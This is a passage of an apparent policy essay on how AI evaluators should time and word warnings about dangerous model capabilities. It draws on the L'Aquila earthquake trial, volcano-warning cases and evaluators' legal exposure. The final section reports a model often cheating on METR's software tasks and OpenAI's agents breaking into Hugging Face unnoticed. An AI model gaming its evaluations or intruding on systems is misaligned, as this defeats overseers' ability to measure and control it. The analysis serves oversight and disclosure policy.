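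The 90 days should run from the first report, whether or not the developer releases the model, because the developer's staff may use it internally for months and a competitor may soon build one with the same ability. The institute could allow one extension of 30 days if a repair is nearly ready, but the developer should not be able to extend the deadline on its own. The public version should include what the model did, how often it succeeded, how strong the evidence is, which safeguards the developer has added and what hospitals should do. It should omit the testers' prompts and tools, and any unrepaired flaws.

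**Anyone can download the model.** Suppose university researchers find that a downloadable biology model could help someone evade the checks DNA manufacturers use to block dangerous orders. The developer can't recall the copies, so the researchers should tell the government institute first, and it should help them reach the manufacturers. They should tell the developer soon afterwards so that it doesn't repeat the problem in its next model. The developer could also withdraw the download, but doing so suddenly might draw attention to the model, so it should agree the timing with the institute.

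The limit is only thirty days because attackers already have access, and people are protected only as long as attackers don't know what the model can do. The limit should fall to seven days if there are signs of misuse, or if thousands of organisations need to act, since nobody can warn that many in secret. The public notice should describe the general type of danger, say what defenders are doing and give the date of the next update. It should omit the model's name and the method, perhaps for years. The public loses little from these omissions when only a few manufacturers can fix the problem. But outsiders can't check a claim about an unnamed model, so a second team should repeat the test privately and say publicly whether it got the same result.

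**The developer disputes the finding.** Suppose the developer in the 40-versus-40 trial objects that the laboratory task has little to do with weapons. It should have 14 days to reply in writing, because it may have found a real error, such as the evaluator testing the wrong version of the model. If the evaluator agrees, it withdraws the finding and tells everyone who received it. Otherwise the institute chooses a second team to review the data. In the meantime, under the four-level scheme, the evaluator would warn organisations that can reduce the danger, because the possible harm is catastrophic. It should send them the developer's objection with the warning.

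After 90 days the evaluator publishes even if the two sides still disagree, because otherwise the developer could delay the warning forever by continuing to object. The public version should contain the counts, the full range of plausible effects, the developer's objection in its own words, the second team's opinion and the result that would settle the disagreement. It should omit hazardous laboratory details and genuine trade secrets, but not results that are merely embarrassing. This timetable works only if the evaluator is free to publish, and some contracts require the developer's approval first.

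### Buried warnings and secret uses

Critics of private warnings reasonably worry that recipients will suppress them. When OpenAI let investigators study the Hugging Face break-in, it limited them to a period that began in late June, although the company had noticed irregular activity in May, according to Mission Local.

A deadline helps only if the evaluator controls it, because a recipient who wants to hide a warning can keep asking for more time. The evaluator can also make the existence of a warning public before its contents. In July 2025 Project Zero began to announce, within a week of reporting a flaw, which company it had told, which product was affected and when the 90-day deadline would expire, but no technical details. An AI evaluator could keep a similar public list, so that anyone could see when a deadline had passed without a publication. For the most hazardous findings, an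 entry might show only the date of the report and the date the public version is due, because there are so few leading developers that even a company's name could be a clue.

Governments may also prefer to use a dangerous capability themselves. America's National Security Agency reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows to spy for more than five years before it told the company. Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017, hackers published the agency's stolen tool in April, and criminals used it in the WannaCry attack in May. Many organisations had not yet installed the fix, and Britain's National Health Service had to cancel thousands of appointments. An earlier warning would have given them years to install it.

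Governments face a less direct conflict between attack and defence with AI models than with software flaws. An agency that wants to keep using a software flaw must leave everyone exposed to it, but it can keep using a capable model while hospitals repair their systems. The agency may still want its targets to stay vulnerable, so evaluators should report to a civilian body whose main job is defence. They should also send a copy to an allied country's testing institute where the law allows. The publication deadline should apply to governments too. If officials want a delay on security grounds, they should have to give written reasons to a reviewer outside the intelligence agencies, and the delay should end on a fixed date.

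These rules have little effect on classified testing, where the government decides what evaluators may reveal. An evaluator that accepts classified work should therefore also run separate tests on harmless tasks and agree beforehand that it can publish the results.

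## Why were the L'Aquila scientists prosecuted?

In October 2012 an Italian court sentenced six scientists and a government official to six years in prison for manslaughter. The seven men had met in L'Aquila to discuss the danger of an earthquake six days before one killed 309 people in and around the city in April 2009. They were not charged with failing to predict the earthquake, though many scientists abroad thought the court had punished them for that. Higher courts later cleared all six scientists and upheld only the conviction of the official, Bernardo De Bernardinis, who had told people on television that there was no danger.

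### Months of tremors

L'Aquila lies in one of the most earthquake-prone parts of Italy, and earthquakes largely destroyed it in 1461 and 1703. A long series of small tremors began in late 2008. Prosecutors counted 69 in January 2009, 78 in February and 100 in March, according to *At Fault?* (Hall, 2011). As a traditional precaution, many local families left the house when the ground shook at night and stayed outside until morning.

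Such swarms of tremors rarely lead to disaster. In 1988 the engineer Giuseppe Grandori and his colleagues studied swarms in three other Italian areas and found that a medium-sized shock preceded a major earthquake within days about 2% of the time. Thomas Jordan, an American seismologist who later reviewed the case, told Hall that such a shock can multiply the short-term risk by 100 to nearly 1,000, although the risk remains very low. For example, if the normal chance of a major earthquake in a given week were 1 in 100,000, it would rise to between 1 in 1,000 and nearly 1 in 100. Under the cost-loss rule, that could justify a family in a fragile house spending a night in the car, but probably not evacuating a city for weeks.

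Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician, made this small risk much harder to discuss. He had set up four home-made detectors for radon, a radioactive gas, because he believed the amount escaping from the ground changed in the day before an earthquake. He posted the readings online and gave predictions to journalists and friends. Scientists had never shown that the method worked, and an international review later found that he had made two false predictions. His warnings still spread and frightened people. Giuliani says that on 30 March civil protection officials cited him for causing public alarm and forbade him to make further statements.

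That afternoon a magnitude 4.1 tremor, one of the strongest so far, shook the city. The mayor closed a primary school and ordered people out of several public buildings. *Disastri naturali e responsabilità penale* (Crispi, 2018) reports that the regional civil protection office responded with a press release saying it expected no further shocks. The office had no more scientific basis for this forecast than Giuliani had for his predictions.

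Guido Bertolaso, the head of the national Civil Protection Department, then called a meeting of experts in L'Aquila for the next day. Officially, the meeting was meant to give residents all the information scientists had about the tremors, but Bertolaso called it a "media operation". In a telephone call that investigators intercepted, he told a regional official that he wanted to silence "any imbecile" and calm people's worries, according to Blitz Quotidiano's *Terremoto L'Aquila, il verbale della commissione*.

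### The interview and the meeting

De Bernardinis, Bertolaso's deputy and a hydraulic engineer, gave a television interview shortly before the meeting on 31 March. He described the tremors as normal for the area and said there was "no danger". He said the scientific community kept assuring him that the situation was favourable because the tremors were continuously releasing energy. When the journalist suggested that everyone have a glass of wine, he agreed and recommended a local red, Montepulciano.

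The theory about energy was wrong. Each whole step in magnitude represents about 32 times more energy, so it would take roughly 2,000 tremors like the one on 30 March to match the energy of the magnitude 6.3 earthquake that followed. Two of the scientists at the meeting, Giulio Selvaggi and Claudio Eva, later told prosecutors that they strongly disagreed with the theory. De Bernardinis's lawyer said his client had only repeated what scientists had told him.

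The experts met for about an hour, in front of nearly a dozen local officials and other non-scientists. Someone asked whether the tremors could lead to an earthquake like the one in 1703. Enzo Boschi, who led Italy's National Institute of Geophysics and Volcanology (INGV), replied that this was unlikely in the short term but that "the possibility cannot be totally excluded". The minutes also record the view that a series of small tremors was no reason to expect a large one. This is defensible if it means that most such series end harmlessly, but a listener could easily miss that the tremors had still raised the risk.

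The experts said little about what would happen if a strong earthquake came. Prosecutors pointed out that one of the experts, the volcanologist Franco Barberi, had led a 1999 survey that found more than 550 masonry buildings in L'Aquila at medium to high risk of collapse. Boschi himself later complained that the meeting had hardly discussed what action to take. Nobody issued the usual formal statement, and nobody wrote up the minutes until after the earthquake.

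Barberi and De Bernardinis held a press conference afterwards with the mayor and a regional official. According to Crispi, De Bernardinis did not correct what he had said in the interview. *Lessons Learned from L'Aquila Trial for Scientists' Communication* (2017) reports that by the next morning at least two television stations and a newspaper had presented his remarks as the scientists' conclusions. Boschi said he didn't know about the press conference until he was back in Rome.

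Shortly before 11 p.m. on 5 April, another strong tremor shook the city, and a second followed at 12.39 a.m. Vincenzo Vittorini, a surgeon, discussed with his wife and nine-year-old daughter whether to spend the night outside, as his father would have done. He remembered the official reassurances and persuaded them to stay. The main earthquake struck at 3.32 a.m. and their block of flats collapsed, killing his wife and daughter. The earthquake injured more than 1,500 people and temporarily displaced about 65,000.

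### Why the trial court convicted all seven

In the indictment, prosecutors named 37 people who had died and five who had been injured, and alleged that the experts' conduct had led them to stay indoors (Tribunale di L'Aquila, 2012). They accused the seven experts of making an "approximate, generic and ineffective" assessment of the risk and giving the public "incomplete, imprecise and contradictory" information. After 31 hearings, the judge, Marco Billi, sentenced each man to six years in prison, two more than the prosecutor had requested, according to Physics World's *L'Aquila verdict quashed*. He also barred them permanently from public office.

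Billi based the duty on a 1992 civil protection law, which made a national commission on major risks responsible for helping to predict and prevent disasters. The law defined prediction broadly, to include studying the causes of disasters and identifying the risks and the areas exposed to them. Billi treated the seven as members of that commission. He thought they should have considered the city's history, its fragile buildings and the frightened population, and given clear, complete information.

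He accepted that nobody could have predicted the earthquake, but argued that an expert can assess a risk without knowing when the event will happen. He also reasoned that if earthquakes can't be predicted, neither can their absence, so the reassurance had no scientific basis. He would not have held the men liable for expressing the same opinions at a scientific conference, Scotti explains in *The Sentence in the L'Aquila Earthquake Trial*, because there they would have had no official duty to the public.

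Engineers can estimate how many buildings a strong earthquake would destroy without knowing its date, and Grandori had published a rough short-term probability. Scotti therefore goes too far in still rejecting the reasoning on the grounds that nobody can predict the risk from an earthquake whose size and timing are unknown. A more serious weakness in the verdict, pointed out by critics whom Crispi cites, is that the judge had not appointed independent experts to establish what a competent assessor would have concluded in March 2009. Without that, he could not show how far the scientists had fallen short.

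### How can reassurance cause a death?

The prosecution also had to show that the seven had caused deaths in an earthquake that nobody could have stopped. For each victim, Billi asked what they usually did during tremors, whether they had heard the message that came out of the meeting, and whether they behaved differently afterwards. Relatives and friends gave the evidence. Maurizio Cora, a lawyer, said that after the tremor on 30 March his family had gone to the grounds of the city's castle. On 5 April they remembered the reassurances and stayed at home, and his wife and two daughters died.

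The judge did not attribute all 37 deaths in the indictment to the seven defendants. One elderly woman could not spend long periods outdoors, so she usually slept near the door during tremors. Her roof fell so quickly that this would not have saved her, so what she had been told made no difference. Some other victims had stayed indoors for unrelated reasons. Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union, puts the number of deaths attributed to the defendants at 29.

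Billi supported his conclusion with a theory of "social representations", in which authoritative information shapes how groups behave. An anthropologist working for the prosecution had applied it to the case using the relatives' accounts. Critics objected that this was circular because it used the same accounts both to build the supposed scientific law and to prove that it applied. Billi said he would have reached the same result from ordinary experience, because people tend to follow official advice when scientists appear to support it.

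The defence argued that the victims had made a free choice, which broke any causal link. This concern is reasonable, because people hear many things before deciding where to sleep. But a decision can be free and still depend on false information. If hikers cross a bridge because a guide said it was safe, and it collapses, the guide's statement is part of the reason they fall. The harder problem is proving that the victims relied on what they were told, because their relatives were describing the victims' thoughts from memory, which grief and publicity after the disaster could have affected.

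### What the higher courts decided

On 10 November 2014 three appeal judges acquitted the six scientists and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended. People waiting outside shouted "shame", according to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*.

Unlike Billi, the appeal judges found that the meeting had not met the legal requirements for an official session of the commission, so they assessed each man's statements separately. They held that the 1992 law was too general to specify how a scientist should analyse a risk. They found no evidence that a different assessment was possible with the knowledge available at the time, and concluded that the scientists' opinions were correct and had not reassured anyone about the short term. Informing the public was the job of the Civil Protection Department, which De Bernardinis represented.

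The judges rejected the anthropological theory because nobody had tested it properly. But they accepted the argument from ordinary experience and checked it against the evidence about each victim. They found that some victims had always gone outside during tremors but stopped after hearing De Bernardinis. For other victims, they were not convinced of this beyond reasonable doubt, so they did not hold him liable for those deaths.

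On 20 November 2015 the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for criminal cases, upheld both the acquittals and the conviction. *Qualche considerazione sulla sentenza di Appello* (Cavallo, 2016) reports that the court spent ten hours on the case. In written reasons that followed in March 2016, the judges said that civil protection officials who inform the public about a danger must be transparent, be scientifically accurate and use clear, unambiguous language. They accused the trial court of trying to put scientific inquiry in a straitjacket. They wrote that scientists should be free to explore ideas among themselves, and that their social responsibility begins when their work becomes public.

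The ruling gives scientists only limited protection. The judges acquitted the six partly because, in the judges' view, they had spoken in a closed meeting of experts. A scientist who gave the same interview as De Bernardinis could not rely on freedom of inquiry in the same way.

The ruling also left some doubt about how cautious officials must be. In an earlier case about the deadly 1998 mudslides at Sarno, the same court had expected officials to prepare for the most destructive outcome they could imagine. It moved away from that standard in the L'Aquila case. The criminal lawyer Domenico Notaro welcomed the change in a round table by Amato, Amato and colleagues (2017), *Colpa informativa e cautele autoprotettive nelle zone ad alto rischio sismico*, but worried that the judges still allowed a duty of care to be based on unsettled science, which could push officials towards extreme caution.

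### Three readings of the case

The prosecutor and the trial judge both accepted that earthquakes are unpredictable, so the charge did not put science on trial, but many scientists thought it did. More than 5,000 signed an open letter supporting the seven, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science called the charges "unfair and naive". They were partly right about the effect of the case, because the 2012 verdict punished scientists for opinions that the appeal judges found scientifically correct. Cavallo, who is not a lawyer and sides with the scientists, thinks the Court of Cassation's remark about a straitjacket supports their view.

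Others thought the trial was about risk communication. Alemanno and Lauta (2014) argued in *The L'Aquila Seven* that the defendants were responsible for not telling the public what they knew, which was that a small risk of a major earthquake remained. The risk consultant David Ropeik made a similar case in Scientific American's *The L Aquila Verdict* and blamed the scientists for leaving town and letting an official speak for them. Both pieces were published before the appeal. The final judgments support this reading for De Bernardinis but not for the scientists, whom the judges did not consider responsible for informing the public.

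A third reading is that officials used the scientists to calm people. Etienne and Palermo, two researchers at the London School of Economics, called the meeting a staged public relations exercise. Boschi came to agree and told la Repubblica that the scientists had been "used" (Caporale, 2014, *Noi scienziati siamo stati usati io la gente non l'avrei rassicurata*). Bertolaso's telephone call is strong evidence that he wanted the meeting to reassure the public. Billi accepted that there had been a media operation, but he treated the scientists as willing participants and thought this made them more guilty.

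A judge acquitted Bertolaso in September 2016 and found nothing criminal in the call, according to AGI (2016). In a later civil case, judges found no proof that the experts, other than De Bernardinis, had set out to reassure people (L'Indipendente's *Terremoto dell'Aquila, nessun risarcimento per gli studenti morti* (2024)). The third reading is therefore better supported as an account of what happened than as a conclusion of the criminal courts.

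De Bernardinis gave the interview before the meeting, so he can't have been reporting what the scientists concluded. Some accounts, including those of Ropeik and of Etienne and Palermo, wrongly put the interview after the meeting. In that case, he might have been summarising the scientists' discussion badly, and they would have had more reason to correct him in public. Even though he spoke first, they could still have corrected the message before 6 April if they had followed the news.

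A civil appeal court cleared the prime minister's office of responsibility for the deaths of seven students and called their decision to stay indoors "incautious", according to Il Sussidiario's *Sentenza choc terremoto L'Aquila*. The criminal courts, however, had convicted De Bernardinis because other people had made the same decision after hearing him. The two results are hard to explain to the families, but they are compatible if the evidence of his influence differed from person to person.

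### What changed for earthquake scientists

The day after the 2012 verdict, the physicist Luciano Maiani resigned as head of the major risks commission and said its members could no longer work calmly. Boschi had already stopped answering journalists' questions. "Scientists have to shut up," he told Hall. Staying silent may protect scientists, but the public would then have to rely on people like Giuliani.

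After the disaster, the Italian government set up the International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting, chaired by Jordan, which gave it better advice. The commission confirmed that no method could reliably predict an individual earthquake. But it recommended operational earthquake forecasting, which means regularly updating the probability of earthquakes and sharing it with the people who must prepare for them. Jordan compares this to a weather report. Small probabilities would still be hard to interpret, but people would see them even in quiet weeks, so they could compare a rise from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 with the usual level.

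The commission also wanted officials to decide in advance which actions each level of probability would justify. That would have helped in L'Aquila, where people argued about whether an earthquake was coming. Jordan told Hall that this was the wrong conversation. Officials could have given advice that was useful whether or not an earthquake came. The seismologist John Mutter, who refused to sign the scientists' open letter, said they should have reminded people how to leave a building or shelter under a table.

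Jordan argues that scientists should describe the hazard and leave decisions about public safety to officials, as American volcano observatories do. INGV has since built a forecasting system for Italy that follows this approach, and at first sent the results to the Civil Protection Department rather than the public. This division of labour makes it clearer who is responsible for what. But Lucy Jones of the US Geological Survey warned after the appeal that a correct forecast has little value if people don't use it correctly, and said scientists must take responsibility for how they communicate.

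The government had also amended the civil protection law by decree in May 2012, before the verdict. Under the new wording, prediction means identifying probable risk scenarios and, "where possible", giving warning and monitoring events. Scotti believes this clearer definition would probably not have supported the manslaughter convictions.

### Does Italy also punish needless alarm?

After the 2012 verdict, INGV warned that researchers could face conviction for saying too little or for causing needless alarm, according to Blitz Quotidiano's *Terremoto L'Aquila, condanna Commissione Grandi Rischi*. Article 658 of the Italian penal code does make it an offence to alarm the authorities or a public service by announcing disasters or dangers that do not exist. The maximum penalty is six months in jail or a fine of €516. A person can be convicted of a minor offence of this kind for carelessness,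 without having lied.

But the article applies only to warnings of a danger that does not exist. An accurate statement that the chance of an earthquake has risen to 1 in 100 describes a real danger, even if no earthquake follows. Firmly predicting an earthquake on a particular day would be much riskier for the forecaster, though even Giuliani's case ended without a conviction.

The best-known investigation of an official followed a warning in January 1985. After a swarm of tremors in the Garfagnana, a mountainous area of north-west Tuscany, civil protection minister Giuseppe Zamberletti called for people to leave their homes. Tens of thousands did, but no major earthquake came. Prosecutors investigated him for causing public alarm, but he was not convicted. Officials of De Bernardinis's generation knew this story, and a defence lawyer brought it up in the L'Aquila case.

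The two legal risks are very unequal, since Zamberletti faced a minor offence while prosecutors said the L'Aquila defendants could get up to 15 years in prison. An official who wanted only to avoid prison would therefore warn too often. In January 2013, three months after the L'Aquila verdict, authorities in the Garfagnana again warned that a stronger tremor might follow, and thousands of people spent the night outside. No destructive earthquake came. Many commentators blamed the verdict for the warning, although officials could have issued it anyway.

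### Mount Ontake and Whakaari

Japanese courts have considered whether scientists can be liable for leaving an alert level too low. Mount Ontake erupted on 27 September 2014, when many hikers were near the summit, and left 63 people dead or missing. The Japan Meteorological Agency had kept the volcano at Level 1, the lowest of five. One of its criteria for considering Level 2 was 50 volcanic earthquakes in a day, and it had recorded 52 on 10 September and 85 the next day. At Level 2, local authorities would have been expected to restrict access to the area around the crater.

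Relatives sued the national government and Nagano Prefecture. In July 2022 a district court rejected their claim but found that the agency had acted unlawfully on 25 September when it kept Level 1 without properly examining possible signs that the ground was swelling. The relatives lost because they could not show that a higher level would have closed the summit in time. In October 2024 the Tokyo High Court also rejected the claim. It did not find the agency's decision unlawful, because the criteria were guidelines that the agency could weigh against its other observations.

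The Ontake case shows how a published trigger can become evidence against the people who wrote it. Causation is also harder to prove after a missing warning than after a false reassurance. The L'Aquila relatives could describe a habit that people had abandoned after being reassured, while the Ontake families had to imagine how officials and hikers would have responded to a warning that nobody issued.

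New Zealand's workplace safety regulator charged GNS Science, the state institute that monitors the country's volcanoes, after the eruption of Whakaari, or White Island, on 9 December 2019. There were 47 people on the volcanic island, most of them tourists, and 22 died. Three weeks before the eruption, GNS had raised the alert to Level 2, the highest level for a volcano that was restless but not erupting. The regulator also charged 12 other organisations and people, including tour companies and the island's owners.

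GNS pleaded guilty to one charge, and in March 2024 a judge fined it NZ$54,000. When helicopter companies flew its staff to the island, GNS had not worked closely enough with them to manage the risk to their pilots. The conviction did not concern the alert level or the tourists' deaths, so it was not punishment for a bad forecast.

| Case | Result | What the court punished |
|---|---|---|
| Garfagnana, 1985 | Investigation without a conviction | Nothing |
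| L'Aquila, 2009 | Six scientists cleared; one official given a suspended two-year sentence | A public reassurance without scientific support |
| Ontake, 2014 | Two courts rejected the families' claims | Nothing, although the first court criticised the agency |
| Whakaari, 2019 | GNS fined NZ$54,000 | Poor coordination over the safety of helicopter pilots |

No final judgment in these cases punished someone for an honest but uncertain warning, or for failing to predict a disaster. Four cases from three legal systems can't establish a general rule, and a failure to warn can also lead to criminal charges. Alemanno and Lauta note that Chilean prosecutors charged three officials with manslaughter for not sounding a tsunami alarm in 2010. Acquittal also doesn't undo the harm of being prosecuted. The L'Aquila proceedings lasted about five years, according to Physics Today's *Italian scientists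 acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015), and the six scientists had manslaughter convictions for two of those years.

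## What legal and professional risks do AI evaluators run?

An AI evaluator can get into trouble for warning about a danger, for keeping quiet, or for telling people that a model is safe. The only conviction that survived in the L'Aquila case was for a false reassurance, but that was a criminal case against a public official. Most AI evaluators are more likely to face a civil claim or lose access to models. No court appears to have ruled on whether an AI evaluator is liable for a warning, a silence or a reassurance, so the legal risks have to be worked out from general law and from mostly American or British cases about other kinds of tester.

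### What a developer could claim after a warning

The simplest claim a developer could bring is breach of contract. An evaluator that tests an unreleased model normally signs a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract to keep certain information secret. If the agreement covers all test results, the evaluator in the 40-versus-40 trial could break it just by publishing how many people succeeded. The developer wouldn't have to show that the figures were wrong. It could ask a court for compensation or for an injunction, which would stop publication. American courts sometimes refuse to enforce an agreement that would hide a crime or a serious danger to the public, but an evaluator can't count on this before it publishes.

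The developer could also claim that the warning revealed a trade secret, meaning valuable information that a company takes reasonable steps to protect. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a company can sue someone who discloses a secret they had a duty to keep. An unreleased model's design and training methods could easily qualify. A public model's dangerous capability is much less likely to qualify, since anyone with an account might discover it. The Act protects people who confidentially disclose a secret to a government official, but only if they are reporting a suspected violation of the law. A model that can help a novice in the laboratory may not violate any law, so an evaluator that privately warned the government about it might not be protected.

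Defamation and product disparagement both require a false statement. Defamation harms a company's reputation, while disparagement harms sales of its product. In the United States, a well-known company suing for defamation usually has to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth. In a disparagement case, it normally also has to prove a specific financial loss.

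Bose tested these rules by suing the magazine Consumer Reports over a 1970 loudspeaker review. The magazine had written that the sound of individual instruments tended to wander "about the room". A trial judge found this false because the sound moved along the wall between the speakers, and ruled for Bose. The Supreme Court sided with the magazine in 1984, 14 years after the review, because a badly chosen word did not prove that the reviewer had lied or been reckless.

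A federal appeals court gave scientists further protection in 2013, in *ONY v. Cornerstone Therapeutics*, a dispute over a journal article that compared drugs for premature babies. It held that a company can't sue over scientific conclusions on an unsettled question if the authors described their data and methods accurately and falsified nothing. An evaluator that publishes its counts, range and method would be well placed to use this argument. The alarming headline about biological weapons would be much harder to defend, because it misstates what the trial tested. English law is less favourable in one respect, since the defendant has to prove that a statement of fact is true. But a company must first show serious financial loss, and the defendant can argue that it reasonably believed publication was in the public interest.

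### Testing without permission

Evaluators who test public models without the developer's agreement avoid NDAs but run other risks. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it an offence to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the second part narrowly, holding that a police officer had not violated the Act by searching a database he was allowed to use, even though he did it for a bribe. Asking a chatbot awkward questions therefore seems unlikely to be a crime by itself. It is less clear whether using prompts to bypass a model's safeguards counts as entering an off-limits part of the computer. In Britain, Parliament passed the Computer Misuse Act 1990 without a defence for well-meaning researchers.

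New AI laws may not help evaluators. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examined ten American state bills on advanced AI and found that they regulate developers rather than researchers, and that none protects security research that uses an AI model. A Michigan bill, for example, would require large developers to plan for cyberattacks "assisted by a foundation model". To comply, a developer may block requests that look like part of an attack, as legitimate testers' requests often do. The bill could therefore hinder someone testing a hospital's defences with the hospital's permission, even though it does not forbid the test.

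A developer can also enforce its terms of service, and it can close an evaluator's account without going to court. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, banned the artist Reid Southen after he showed that its model could closely reproduce scenes from films. Lawsuits are rarer but more expensive. In 2023 the social media company X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had published critical research about the platform, and accused it of collecting posts in breach of X's terms. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2024 and concluded that X wanted to punish the group for its speech. X appealed. Neither dispute was about dangerous capabilities, but both show that technology companies sometimes act against people who publish unwelcome findings.

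### Silence and false reassurance

Keeping quiet is usually the safest legal choice for an outside evaluator. English and American courts don't normally require people to protect strangers from someone else's actions. One exception is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which California's Supreme Court held that psychotherapists must take reasonable care to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens. Someone hurt in an AI-assisted attack would have trouble relying on that case, because an evaluator doesn't have a therapist's relationship with the attacker and rarely knows who the victims will be. State reporting laws such as SB 53 put the duty to report on developers.

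An evaluator that calls a model safe is in a weaker position, because people may act on what it said. Anyone harmed as a result could sue for negligence, but they would have to show that the evaluator owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused their loss. Claimants could include a company that adopted the model because of the report, or a member of the public injured by an attacker who used the model. The developer could also sue if careless testing led it to release a model it later had to withdraw, although its contract with the evaluator would probably limit the claim.

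Courts have disagreed about when safety testers owe a duty to outsiders. In 1969 a California appeal court allowed a woman who had slipped in new shoes to sue the publisher of Good Housekeeping, which had given them its seal of approval. English judges have been more protective when the loss is financial. In a 1995 case, a ship classification society's surveyor had let a damaged ship sail after temporary repairs, and it sank with its cargo. The House of Lords held that the society owed the cargo's owners no duty, partly because it was a non-profit working for safety at sea. Three years later, the Court of Appeal held that an inspector who had passed a home-built aircraft as fit to fly did owe a duty to a passenger injured in it. The outcome differed because the passenger was physically injured, so a non-profit AI evaluator shouldn't assume its good purpose would protect it if people were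 hurt.

AI evaluators could face large legal claims, as the German testing company TÜV Rheinland did. It had certified the quality controls of a French firm that secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone. Germany's highest civil court rejected one patient's claim against TÜV in 2017, but a Paris appeal court found the company negligent in 2021 in a case brought by many more women. A duty of care would be harder to establish for AI evaluators, because they mostly publish reports that no law requires, while TÜV issued formal certificates that the manufacturer needed to sell the implants.

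Causation would be even harder to prove. Suppose an evaluator carelessly reports that a model has no dangerous hacking ability, and criminals then use it to shut down a hospital. A patient's family would have to show that a better test would have led the developer to restrict the model, that the criminals could not have used a different model, and that the attack would then have failed. If each of these was 70% likely and independent of the others, the chance of all three would be about 34%, and civil courts normally require more than 50%. Judges don't usually multiply probabilities like this, but the example shows how a claim can fail even when every step is plausible.

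The family would have a stronger case if the hospital had read the report and cancelled a planned security upgrade because of it. An evaluator should therefore be especially careful with sentences like "our test would probably have found this ability", because they encourage that kind of reliance. The evaluator should also name any uses of the model that it didn't examine.

### Government evaluators

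American government evaluators have much more protection. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue the United States for its employees' negligence, but with broad exceptions. It excludes claims over "discretionary functions", which are decisions that involve policy judgement, and claims over misrepresentation (including careless misstatements), libel and slander. A developer could not use the Act to sue over a defamatory report by CAISI, the federal testing centre, and a hospital's claim that it lost money by trusting a mistaken report would probably fail too. A separate law generally protects employees from personal liability for negligence in their official work. Independent contractors don't count as employees under the Act, so a private evaluator hired by CAISI can't assume it has the same immunity.

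*Brown v. United States* shows how far the first exception can reach. In November 1980 a storm that the National Weather Service had not forecast caught lobster boats off New England, and several fishermen died. The trial judge blamed the government for failing to repair a faulty weather buoy in the area or tell fishermen about the missing readings, and awarded the families $1.25 million. An appeal court reversed the decision in 1986, reasoning that weather forecasting was uncertain and that the government had to choose how much to spend on it and how far people could rely on the result. An AI institute that missed a danger because it had chosen to run only quick tests could make a similar argument.

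The protection has gaps. In 1955 the Supreme Court held that once the Coast Guard had decided to run a lighthouse, it had to take reasonable care to keep the light working or warn sailors that it was out. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the court allowed a family to sue over a polio vaccine that had infected their baby. The family alleged that an agency had licensed the vaccine without receiving test data that the rules required, and officials have no discretion to ignore a mandatory rule. CAISI might lose the discretionary-function defence if it adopted a binding trigger and then failed to act on it, although it could still rely on the misrepresentation exception. An agency that worries about this may prefer vague guidelines, even though clear triggers give the public better warnings.

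Britain has no equivalent list of exceptions. The Crown Proceedings Act 1947 lets people sue government departments for negligence much as they would sue a private body. The main obstacle is proving a duty of care. In *Tindall v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024), police officers put up a warning sign after a crash on an icy road, then removed it and left while the road was still icy. A driver died in another crash soon afterwards. The Supreme Court held that the police had owed him no duty, because public bodies are generally not liable for failing to protect people from a danger they did not create. Public bodies can be liable if they make matters worse, for example by stopping someone else from giving protection that the public body knew or should have known about.

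By that reasoning, the UK's AI Security Institute would probably not be liable for keeping quiet about a dangerous model. It could be liable for a false reassurance that led a hospital to drop a precaution, especially if it had advised the hospital directly. No British court appears to have decided such a case.

Government staff take a greater personal risk when they disclose information without permission. American federal employees who unlawfully reveal a company's trade secrets must lose their jobs and can go to prison for up to a year. Staff in either country can be prosecuted for leaking classified information. An official who finds a serious danger in a classified test could therefore be prosecuted for revealing it without permission, but runs little legal risk by staying silent.

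### Keeping the developer's goodwill

A developer that dislikes an evaluator can withhold its next model instead of suing. METR described this pressure unusually openly in its Frontier Risk Report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The four companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made small corrections and additions in response, but told them it was giving notice, not asking permission.

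The companies still had considerable influence. Each could leave without explanation, and without readers knowing, at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. Each could also remove or anonymise that information. METR mentioned a removal only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some interesting supporting details disappeared without any note.

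METR acknowledged that its need for good relationships with companies had affected its decisions. It objected to removals only when it had a fairly strong reason, tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. METR stood by its conclusions, and any careful author might cut such claims. But equally weak flattering claims would not have threatened the relationships, so the cuts could have made the companies look slightly better than the evidence justified. One reader commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

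METR had less freedom in much of its earlier work. In November 2025 it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under an NDA, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's post. Such reviews don't necessarily change the result. After METR's earlier evaluation of GPT-5, Lucas Sato said METR had removed details of the assurances OpenAI gave, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some background to an interim report. He said these cuts didn't affect the conclusions or tone.

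The more independent terms of the Frontier Risk Report did not become standard. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under another NDA with an approval clause. The two organisations had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR said the review did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

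That evaluation also shows the danger of reassuring people on the basis of limited access. The model often cheated on METR's software tasks. METR estimated that it could complete tasks of about 11 hours half the time if cheating attempts counted as failures, and tasks of more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered neither figure robust. It was reassured, though, that OpenAI had detected and reported the model's bad behaviour, because this suggested that the company would also catch something worse. Within weeks, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without OpenAI noticing. METR had, however, warned that nobody could properly check a company's monitoring without deep access to its internal systems.

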